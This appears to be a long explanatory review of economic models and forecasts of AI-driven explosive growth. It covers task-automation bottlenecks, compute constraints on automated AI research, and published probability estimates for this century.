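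The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list 150 essential tasks and judge in which years machines did each one. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 4.2 per cent in computer manufacturing.

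Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation was half as fast as they measured, the estimated lower bound on machines' advantage over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The share of growth that would have been lost without automation since 1950 also depends on the chosen elasticity, rising from 57 per cent at 0.1 to 134 per cent at 0.5. A share above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen.

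### Simulated growth this century

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a research equation with returns of about one third, close to the usual estimate for the American economy. New ideas improve machines more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks and output rises. Research receives a constant share of output, so its funding rises too. A single automation process covers production and research, so automating a task in a factory also makes it cheaper in a laboratory.

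They simulate two scenarios. In the slower one, machines' advantage over people keeps growing by 3.6 percentage points a year, as in private business since 1950. In the faster one, it grows by 9.5 points a year, as in computer manufacturing. In his slides, Jones calls the faster scenario "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

In the March draft's slower scenario, growth in American income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The draft also puts incomes in 2060 at 13 per cent above the level constant growth would produce. That doesn't fit the growth rates, because a steady climb to 2.5 per cent in 2075 would put incomes only about 7 per cent above trend by 2060 and 13 per cent above it about 15 years later. Jones's May slides raise the simulated growth rates by about 0.1 percentage points.

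The faster scenario assumes that all machines improve as fast as computer manufacturing has. In the May slides, growth in this scenario is 4.7 per cent at the start, 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040. In the March draft, growth reaches only 9.6 per cent by 2040, but income still becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. If no tasks stay human, growth has to pass 30 per cent before that date, so the model produces explosive growth within a few decades.

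The dates in the faster scenario are already too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 per cent a year, and income per person in the United States has grown far more slowly since then. The scenario also applies the record of one unusually successful industry to the whole economy, including construction and nursing.

Each speed has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks. In the first, machines take over all of them by some date. In the second, people keep a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third, they keep 3 per cent for good. In the slower scenario, the three versions are almost indistinguishable for 75 years. Whether machines will ever do everything therefore hardly affects growth this century unless automation speeds up first.

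### Elasticity and pace in one formula

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ (phi). If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth is hyperbolic when Φ is above one. They show that, approximately,

Φ = (people's rate of improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

with every rate measured at the start of the simulation. The top line is the growth of labour's effective productivity, and the bottom line is the growth of the output that pays for research. If output growth of 1 per cent brings more than 1 per cent of extra productivity, growth accelerates without limit.

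Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and that total output initially grows by 3 per cent. The table gives Φ for different elasticities and speeds of automation.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year, per cent | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (private business) | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 4 (computer manufacturing) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

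The first row shows why successive drafts reached different conclusions about hyperbolic growth. In January, using an elasticity of 0.5 and a more exact calculation, Jones and Tonetti found a Φ of 1.40 and estimated that the singularity would come after 178 years. In March, using an elasticity of 0.3, they found a Φ of 0.95. At that value, growth levels off at 19 per cent a year, but takes far more than a century to reach that rate. Small errors in Φ matter a great deal here, since the same formula gives long-run growth of 32 per cent a year if Φ is 0.97.

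The elasticity seems to have changed again since then. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives it as 0.2. Other inputs must have changed too, because simulated growth in 2040 in the faster scenario rose from 9.6 to 13 per cent after March, while a lower elasticity alone should have reduced it.

### How fast would machines have to take over?

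The ceiling formula also gives the pace of automation that explosive growth would require. For the ceiling to rise by 30 per cent a year, machines would have to take over about 12 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year at an elasticity of 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.3 or 19 per cent at 0.2. The measured rate since 1950 has been 1.7 per cent a year. At 17 per cent a year, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 per cent to 1 per cent in 16 years.

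Growth at that pace would be explosive but not hyperbolic, because automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year raises the ceiling at a constant rate. Hyperbolic growth requires automation to keep speeding up.

The pace at which growth becomes hyperbolic despite bottlenecks follows from combining the ceiling formula with Davidson and colleagues' condition for hyperbolic growth. Suppose that whenever the amount of AI work rises by 1 per cent, the share of tasks that people do falls by η (eta) per cent. The ceiling then rises by η/(1 − σ) per cent. While human tasks limit output, this ratio plays the part that the automation share f played in the original condition. With the same returns to research and equal progress in all four sectors, growth is hyperbolic if

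η/(1 − σ) > 0.13

At an elasticity of 0.5, each tenfold increase in AI work would have to reduce the human share of all tasks by about 14 per cent, for example from 20 to 17 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.3, the share would have to fall by 19 per cent, from 20 to about 16 per cent. If better chips and software contributed nothing to the feedback, the threshold would be 0.65 instead of 0.13, and each tenfold increase in AI work would have to cut the human share by more than half.

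The historical record is near the lower of these figures. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share of tasks in American private business fell from 45 to 19 per cent between 1975 and 2023. If the number of transistors on a chip rose 50 million-fold over those years, the human share fell by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. That probably overstates the effect of computing, since total computing grew faster than transistors per chip, and much of the automation had nothing to do with computers.

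The condition fails if any share of tasks stays human for good, because the human share then stops falling and the ceiling stops rising. If 3 per cent of tasks remained human and the elasticity were 0.3, effective labour could still grow about fourteenfold from its present level as machines took over the rest. That is enough for ten years of growth at 30 per cent. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. People would spend a growing share of their income on those slowly improving services, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

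Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some tasks for at least several decades, including caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones also cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a well-known 2005 robot race. That example supports the claim that automation is slow, but not that bottlenecks are permanent, since the cars now drive themselves.

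### What the critics dispute

Most criticism of Jones and Tonetti concerns the pace of automation or the forces that determine it. Few critics dispute that the elasticity is below one.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) responds to the January draft and objects mainly to how its model works. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at bottlenecks, because a scarce task becomes more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. The model also treats all ideas alike, so AI progress cannot speed up further AI progress separately from the rest of the economy. Changing either assumption would make automation speed up sooner, even with the same elasticity.

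How much it helps to aim research at bottleneck tasks depends on why people still do them. More money should help if companies have neglected to automate these tasks because leaving them to people was cheap, but it may achieve little if the tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's data do not distinguish between these explanations.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows through investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already fully replace people at any task the machines can do, so having more machines would not remove a bottleneck caused by tasks that no machine can do. Digital workers would matter if they could do tasks that ordinary machines cannot. Coey also suggests that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together. Better AI would then make people more productive at those tasks, and the assumed improvement of 0.5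 per cent a year would be too low.

A broader objection is that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than 40 years of data, while the most relevant evidence about AI comes from the past three to five years. Coey argues that AI may change the research equation itself, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. He supports this with anecdotes but gives no estimate, and he accepts that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

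Bayesian Investor disputes the pace and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, expecting robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The elasticity would stop mattering once machines had taken over the last human tasks that growth depends on, though limits such as energy would remain.

The post's main evidence is the rapid lengthening of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Those tasks are cognitive, and the post assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. It cites work on robot dexterity, which shows that robots can learn difficult movements but doesn't show that they can perform them reliably and cheaply in every workplace. If general-purpose robots did arrive by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's own equations would produce much faster growth, so the disagreement is about when machines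 will be able to do the work, not about economics.

Bayesian Investor also attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations almost entirely to the elasticity. That is right if the comparison is with an elasticity close to one, which would remove the ceiling. But the pace matters more within the range they have used. Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases Φ by about half, while moving from the pace of private business to that of computer manufacturing roughly doubles it.

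Part of the blog's argument concerns substitution. Bayesian Investor accepts that care for people with dementia or professional sport might stay human, but denies that industrial growth depends on either. An elasticity of substitution below one makes every task essential by assumption, including sport. This assumption is plainly too strong for a factory that builds robots, but it is more reasonable for total output valued at market prices, because people who had plenty of manufactured goods would probably spend more of their income on what only other people could provide.

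## Can AI research speed up without more computing power?

AI research can also have bottlenecks, and its scarce input may be computing power rather than human work. Researchers think of ways to improve AI software, then run experiments on chips to see which work. Automated researchers would make thinking abundant, but the number of chips available for experiments would still depend on how many factories deliver. Software could improve quickly on existing chips if careful thought can replace experiments; otherwise, automated researchers would have to wait for more chips.

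The table shows how much the effect of a thousandfold increase in thinking depends on the answer when the compute for experiments stays the same. In these calculations, compute has two thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI.

| Elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking | Research effort, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
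| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | about 170 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They got 2.58 with one measure of experiments and a value near zero with another.

### The condition for acceleration on fixed chips

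Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1, software then grows hyperbolically when the returns to software research (r) exceed 1, the same condition as in models that ignore compute for experiments.

If the elasticity is exactly one, software progress accelerates only if r multiplied by the weight of thinking exceeds 1. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates meets that condition at a weight of one third. If the elasticity is below one, software progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

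### What wages and chip prices reveal

A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible uses more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the strength of this response reveals the elasticity. In logarithms,

ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with a separate constant for each company. They took staff numbers from a business database and the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources.

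Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when two inputs are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The alternative version counts experiments at the size of the company's largest training run, assuming that larger models need larger tests. A company with as much compute for research as for its largest run can do one full-size experiment. Better software does not raise that number, because it makes research compute and the training run equally more productive. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

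The same history can imply a high elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, or none, depending on how compute is measured. In a hypothetical company, staff numbers stay the same while wages double, the price of a FLOP falls by 90 per cent, and both research compute and the largest training run grow a thousandfold. Measured in FLOP, labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute and each researcher uses 1,000 times as much compute, so the elasticity is about 2.3. Measured in full-size experiments, which grow with the largest training run, the elasticity is zero, because each experiment costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher.

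### Which measure is right?

The choice depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. As long as this advantage stays constant, it does not change the estimated elasticity or the condition for an explosion. Compute would become less of a constraint only if automated researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests.

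In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might improve the methods for doing so. However, as frontier models keep growing, small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

The data cannot settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that their near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites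 an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute rather than one third of it. The two figures may define research compute differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about it.

The standard error also understates the uncertainty in the finding that compute and labour are substitutes. The elasticity falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards. With another way of calculating compute prices it is 0.89, below the threshold of one at which the condition for an explosion changes. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar. The estimate based on full-size experiments stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks, but every check uses the same assumed ratio.

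They admit several other weaknesses. The sample has only four companies, and staff numbers include people who do no research. The model treats all researchers as equally able. Companies were also scaling up their training runs throughout the period, which explains much of the variation. Research needs may have influenced both wages and compute use.

A better test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI agents in place of human researchers, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

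### How AI agents use compute

Automated research projects provide some evidence of how much AI research depends on computing power. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project that cost about $11,800, most of which paid for chips for experiments and 9 per cent for running the AI agents. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a ten-week project in which training models and waiting for chips took about 90 per cent of the time. If thinking has a weight of 9 per cent and the elasticity of substitution is one, a thousandfold increase in thinking less than doubles research output.

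Better planning can save some of this compute. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that agents spent only 52 per cent of their chip time on work the answer needed. Another 22 per cent went on unnecessary work, and the chips were idle for the rest. Software that helped the agents plan removed more than 80 per cent of the extra time they took to reach an answer. But eliminating all the waste would only about double the useful work from the same chips.

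More compute does not necessarily help today's agents. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents' scores barely correlated with the chip time they used. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that faster chips brought no consistent improvement, and attributes this to the agents' poor experimental design. These results suggest that better thinking would help now, but they come from projects far smaller than a frontier training run, so they do not show that better thinking could replace full-size experiments.

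### Fields where experiments matter most

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the "weak links" estimates) applies similar reasoning to research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025). In his model of a research team with a fixed budget, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

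For the last of these, he uses an elasticity of 0.5, based on a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams with different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. The table gives the largest possible effect of AI when machines initially account for a third of research spending.

| What AI achieves | Rate of progress, as a multiple |
|---|---|
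| Unlimited productivity at half the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| Unlimited productivity at all the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| The same, plus a quarter of the tasks people do | 4 |
| The same, plus 90 per cent of the tasks people do | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at the others. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments. Researchers could use his method to measure these differences by listing a field's tasks, comparing AI with people on each one, and varying the inputs experimentally to see how strong the bottlenecks are.

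AI research produces software, but its costs resemble those of an experimental science. If thinking accounted for a third of the cost and became free, Jones's formula would give a 2.25-fold acceleration. Even that figure assumes the company could spend the savings on more chips. With a fixed number of chips, the acceleration would be 1.5-fold, as in the first table.

### Cheaper thinking and wider abilities

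AI must also supply enough thinking on a fixed number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides this into two requirements. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. Even if AI can do every task, the company's research effort cannot exceed that of 10,000 researchers, because being able to do more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more widely. If AI can do only half the tasks, the tasks left to humans limit research effort to that of about 5,900 researchers, however efficient the AI becomes. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks.

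Capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research. Tadepalli shows that software progress accelerates on a fixed supply of chips only if both returns exceed 1. The lower return determines the long-run result, so faster progress in one area cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

For efficiency, he divides a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year and gets returns of 1.07. His estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work, based on how long people needed for 96 of METR's tasks. These figures give returns of 3.45 for capability.

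Tadepalli then ran a Monte Carlo analysis with 200,000 draws, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input distributions to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws, which is a firmer result.

Efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from 9 per cent growth a year to more than a threefold increase. Leaving out the lowest would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. The capability result is less sensitive to any single input. Capability returns stay above 1 with either the slowest automation rate in his range or an elasticity of zero between tasks, although the two together would reduce them to about 0.5. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring,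 so they may make research look easier to automate than it is.

The model leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Counting it as a research input would raise input growth to about 1.15 a year and lower the efficiency returns to 0.8. If nothing could replace full-size experiments, even meeting both of his conditions would not be enough. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient.

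Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research productivity rises when AI improves, which avoids having to choose an elasticity. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI. AI research could accelerate on fixed compute only if each extra point raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents launched, and they think this figure has been rising. The estimate relies on reported gains among engineers, so it could be too high if faster engineers still have to wait for experiments.

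### Growth paced by software or by chips

If thinking can replace experiments, software's ability to accelerate on its own depends on whether the returns to software research exceed 1, and estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The acceleration could be fast, because a company can use improved AI in its own research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues contrast this with hardware, where improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

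If experiments are irreplaceable, software progress depends on the supply of chips. More chips would be enough only if companies increased research compute faster than the size of their largest training runs. If both grew at the same rate, the number of full-size experiments would stay the same.

For the wider economy, a low elasticity affects when hyperbolic growth happens more than how much automation it requires. In Davidson and colleagues' model, if AI contributes nothing to software research, the threshold for automation in all sectors rises only from 13 to 15 per cent. But the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years would not reach one at all without that contribution.

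Chip research might face the same problem, since it needs laboratories and test production as well as ideas. If AI contributed nothing to chip research either, the threshold would rise to 65 per cent. Growth could still exceed 30 per cent a year without faster research if AI workers were cheap enough, but only after factories had built the chips to run them.

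## What probabilities have been given for this century, and how was each reached?

Published estimates for this century range from "more than 10 per cent" to near certainty, mainly because they describe different events. Some are for growth above 30 per cent a year, some are for the arrival of AI that might cause it, and one is for the date at which the value given by an equation becomes infinite. The best-known estimates date from 2020 to 2023, before most of the recent rise in AI spending.

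Two of the estimates extend the record of past growth into the future. Roodman fitted an equation to that record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and Davidson built a modified version for his 2021 report. Ajeya Cotra based her 2020 estimate on a comparison of AI training with the human brain. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson simulated when AI could do all cognitive work. Matthew Barnett published a personal forecast in a May 2023 article for Epoch AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu gave theirs in their review of the arguments.

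| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability, per cent | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 2020 | Output becomes infinite in the fitted equation | 2047 / 2100 | 50 / almost 100 | Equation fitted to output since 10,000 BCE |
| Davidson, 2021 | Sustained growth above 30 per cent a year | 2093 | 50 | Random draws from past changes in growth |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that drives growth to 20–30 per cent a year | 2050 / 2100 | 50 / 80 | Date when the training compute becomes affordable |
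| Davidson, 2021 | Explosive growth | 2100 | More than 10 | Two judged lower bounds, multiplied |
| Davidson, 2021 | Output per person grows by over 30 per cent a year for more than ten years | Starts before 2100 | About 30 | Chain of judged probabilities |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | 2043 / 2100 | 50 / 89 | Monte Carlo analysis |
| Barnett for Epoch AI, 2023 | Output or energy use passes 130 per cent of its earlier peak, or fewer than a billion people remain | 2043 / 2100 | 47 / 78 | Judgement informed by a compute model |
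| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Widespread automation, then explosive growth | 2100 | About 50 | Judgement after a review of arguments |

Only the two extrapolations of past growth give a date for growth above 30 per cent without relying on anyone's judgement about AI. Every other figure either is for a different event or depends on someone's opinion of how AI would affect the economy.

The estimates come from closely connected researchers. Roodman, Cotra and Davidson were colleagues at Open Philanthropy, which also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Davidson relied on Cotra's work in both of his reports. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

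### Extending the historical record

Roodman's equation lets the growth rate rise with the size of the world economy and adds random shocks to represent events such as plagues and depressions. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and calculated when output would become infinite. The median year is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063. He calculated a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite.

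That tiny number allows for random events and for error in fitting the equation, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to data up to a given year and comparing its prediction for the next data point with the actual figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions. If the equation were right, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of three such results in a row anywhere among his 14 tests. Since 1990, output has been lower than the equation predicts. The equation fails to predict both the speed of the Industrial Revolution and the steadiness of recent growth, which is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a forecast.

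A similar extrapolation has already failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve of world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman doesn't offer 2047 as a prediction either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could surge, collapse or do both. When he added natural resources to a version with several inputs, output took off, used up the resources and then crashed. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) argues that an impossible prediction of infinite output does not by itself discredit the method, because limits such as finite resources can keep output finite. He considers AI the most plausible cause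 of another economic explosion but gives no probability for it.

Davidson used Roodman's equation to obtain a median date of 2043 for growth above 30 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065. He thought these dates were too early. The equation treats slow growth in recent decades as bad luck that will not continue, although one slow decade is usually followed by another. Its median growth rate for 2019 was therefore 7.1 per cent, more than twice the actual rate.

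Davidson's alternative starts from the present growth rate. He divided history into periods in which output grew by 60 per cent and measured how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project growth, his model draws from those past changes at random, with more weight on recent ones.

On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40 per cent each time world output has doubled. If growth started at 3 per cent in 2025 and followed that average exactly, output would double seven times in 76 years and growth would pass 30 per cent around 2100. Davidson's model gives a median date of 2093 for explosive growth, with a 10 per cent chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15 per cent chance that it never happens.

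Neither extrapolation accounts for the break around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more people. The 50 per cent chance by 2093 therefore applies only if something restores the old feedback loop, as AI might. Davidson says he does not take the precise numbers seriously. He used them to show that explosive growth this century remains plausible after correcting two faults in Roodman's equation, and he left them out when calculating his own probability.

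### From the arrival of AI to explosive growth

Cotra calculates when someone could afford the compute to train transformative AI. She does not calculate its effect on growth, which is part of her definition of such AI. Someone could accept her compute calculation but doubt that AI that capable would raise growth to 20 or 30 per cent, and so give such growth a probability well below 80 per cent.

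Davidson examined that effect by taking published growth models and adding robots that could do any worker's job at lower cost. Most of the models in which research drives growth then predicted accelerating growth.

Davidson had two reasons to trust such models. One was a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Ranking the regions by population in 10,000 BCE gives the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. He notes that other causes may have contributed, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate.

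His other reason was that economists have struggled to explain why growth should stay constant. In many models, growth is constant only if one parameter has an exact value, and even a slight change sends growth towards infinity or zero. He therefore gave more weight to the possibility that the steady growth since 1900 is temporary. This does not favour explosive growth in particular, since growth could also slow down.

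The models do not produce a probability. Davidson supplied that himself, in an appendix, by judging four quantities.

| Judgement | Probability, per cent |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top worker could do remotely | 45 |
| Such AI would tend to cause explosive growth | 80 |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75 |
| Explosive growth happens without such AI | 2 |

Combining them gives

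0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

which he rounds to 30 per cent.

The 45 per cent is a weighted average of three forecasts. Davidson gave 70 per cent of the weight to Cotra's framework. Her best guess implied a 70 per cent chance by 2080, but he used 50 per cent, mainly because he was less confident that AI could learn to do long projects from short exercises. He split the remaining weight between surveys of AI researchers, which he took to imply 45 per cent, and his own earlier report, which used historical analogies and gave 15 per cent.

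He chose 2080 as the deadline because growth could take a few decades to reach 30 per cent after the AI arrived. He considers this cautious and expects the delay to last years rather than decades.

He started with 80 per cent, the weight he puts on theories in which research drives growth. He raised it to 90 per cent because several other theories also predict explosive growth with full automation. He then cut it to 80 per cent because all of these models may fail in an economy that no longer needs human labour. He says he did very little research for the allowance for bottlenecks.

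Davidson would have put the chance of explosive growth given such AI at about 75 per cent if he had judged it directly, instead of the 60 per cent that the chain implies. That change alone would raise the final result from 28 to 35 per cent. He says that on a different day his answer might have been as low as 15 or as high as 60 per cent.

The main text of the same report gives a more cautious figure of "more than 10 per cent". Davidson reached it by multiplying the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30 per cent) by the probability that explosive growth follows (more than a third). This figure is consistent with his best guess of 30 per cent for explosive growth because it is a lower bound that he was confident in.

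Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 per cent probability, which, as his appendix shows, includes the chance that sufficiently advanced AI is never developed. If such AI is developed, his probability is about 60 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu report this conditional probability as 30 per cent, about half the correct figure.

The appendix also sets a stricter condition than the usual definition of explosive growth. Output per person has to grow by more than 30 per cent a year for more than ten years, so a short surge would not count. The chance that growth passes 30 per cent in at least one year must therefore be somewhat higher.

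Davidson's most likely outcome was in fact a slowdown. He gave about 40 per cent to growth in output per person near or below 1.5 per cent a year, 25 per cent to growth at roughly the recent pace, and 8 per cent to a lasting rise above 5 per cent that never became explosive. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100.)

### Simulated dates for full automation

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI could do all cognitive tasks before 2100 in 89 per cent of simulations. The median date was 2043, which Davidson compares with 2053 from Cotra's method. He used the same distribution for the training requirement but allowed larger training budgets and included AI's help with research.

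The simulation also tracks world output, whose annual growth takes a median of 2.4 years to rise from 5 to 20 per cent. In a tenth of runs this takes less than nine months, and in another tenth it takes more than 12 years. Median annual growth is about 3 per cent ten years before full automation, 9 per cent five years before and 33 per cent two years before. Most runs that reach full automation this century therefore also reach explosive growth slightly before it.

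The simulations leave out delays in adopting AI and political decisions to stop, and they assume that enough compute can produce AI that does everything. The figure of nearly 89 per cent is therefore not Davidson's own probability of explosive growth.

Davidson's inputs are also judgements. He chose a range for the training requirement, the returns to research and each of the other uncertain quantities, and a computer calculated what they imply together. The 89 per cent is the probability of full automation by 2100 if his ranges and equations are right.

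In the simulations, takeoff (the time AI takes to go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them) lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years, leaving out the fastest and slowest tenth of cases. Davidson widened this by eye to his own range of 0.3 to 20 years, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in training and deploying AI. He described his views as "massively in flux".

These results imply that capable AI will arrive much earlier than Davidson assumed in 2021, when he gave it a 45 per cent chance of arriving by 2080. Of the later simulations, 80 per cent reach full automation by about 2070. Putting that 80 per cent into the 2021 calculation raises the probability of explosive growth from 28 to about 48 per cent. If the simulations replace only the forecast from Cotra's framework, and the other two forecasts keep their old values and weights, the result is about 40 per cent. Neither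 figure is Davidson's own. Both calculations keep his 2021 view of AI's effect on growth, so the increases come entirely from assuming that AI arrives earlier.

### A forecast that allows for delay

Barnett's forecast for Epoch AI begins by estimating the training requirement differently, with a method he calls the Direct Approach. It assumes that an AI is at least as competent as human experts if nobody can tell its work from theirs. Researchers have measured how the errors of language models shrink as training compute grows. Barnett uses those measurements to calculate how much text a judge would need to read to distinguish a model's writing from a person's.

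The more compute a model is trained with, the more text a judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. Barnett concludes that, with 2022 software, less than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to make the two roughly indistinguishable over passages longer than a typical scientific paper. He treats this as an upper limit because other ways of building such an AI may need less compute than imitating people. But the measurements came from ordinary internet text, and scientific work may be harder to imitate.

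Barnett's forecast centres on a requirement of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 software and has a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000 in either direction. He chose this central value by judgement, and it is about a thousand times lower than the calculated upper limit.

On that basis, he expected transformative AI within 15 years if there were no wars, heavy regulation or other major delays. He moved his median to 2045 to allow for such delays and for the chance that his model is wrong. The table compares his probabilities with Davidson's simulations.

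| Before the year | Davidson's simulations: AI could do all cognitive tasks, per cent | Barnett: transformative AI, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 10 | 18 |
| 2043 | about 50 | 47 |
| 2070 | about 80 | 66 |
| 2100 | 89 | 78 |

Davidson and Barnett give similar figures for 2043 but disagree greatly about how much compute is required. Davidson's median requirement is 10,000 times Barnett's, and with a requirement nearer to Barnett's, Davidson's median date was 2034. Barnett's dates are later than 2034 largely because he adds delays that Davidson's model does not include. Those delays also explain why Barnett gives a 22 per cent probability of no transformative AI this century.

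Barnett's definition of transformative AI is close to a definition of explosive growth. One of his three criteria, that world output exceeds 130 per cent of its earlier peak, is the test that Erdil and Besiroglu use. He added a criterion for energy consumption in case statistics missed the growth, and one for a collapse of the human population in case AI caused a catastrophe instead of a boom. Meeting any one criterion is enough, so his 78 per cent is an upper limit on the probability he gives to measured explosive growth before 2100. He expects faster growth to be the main effect, so his probability for growth alone may not be much lower.

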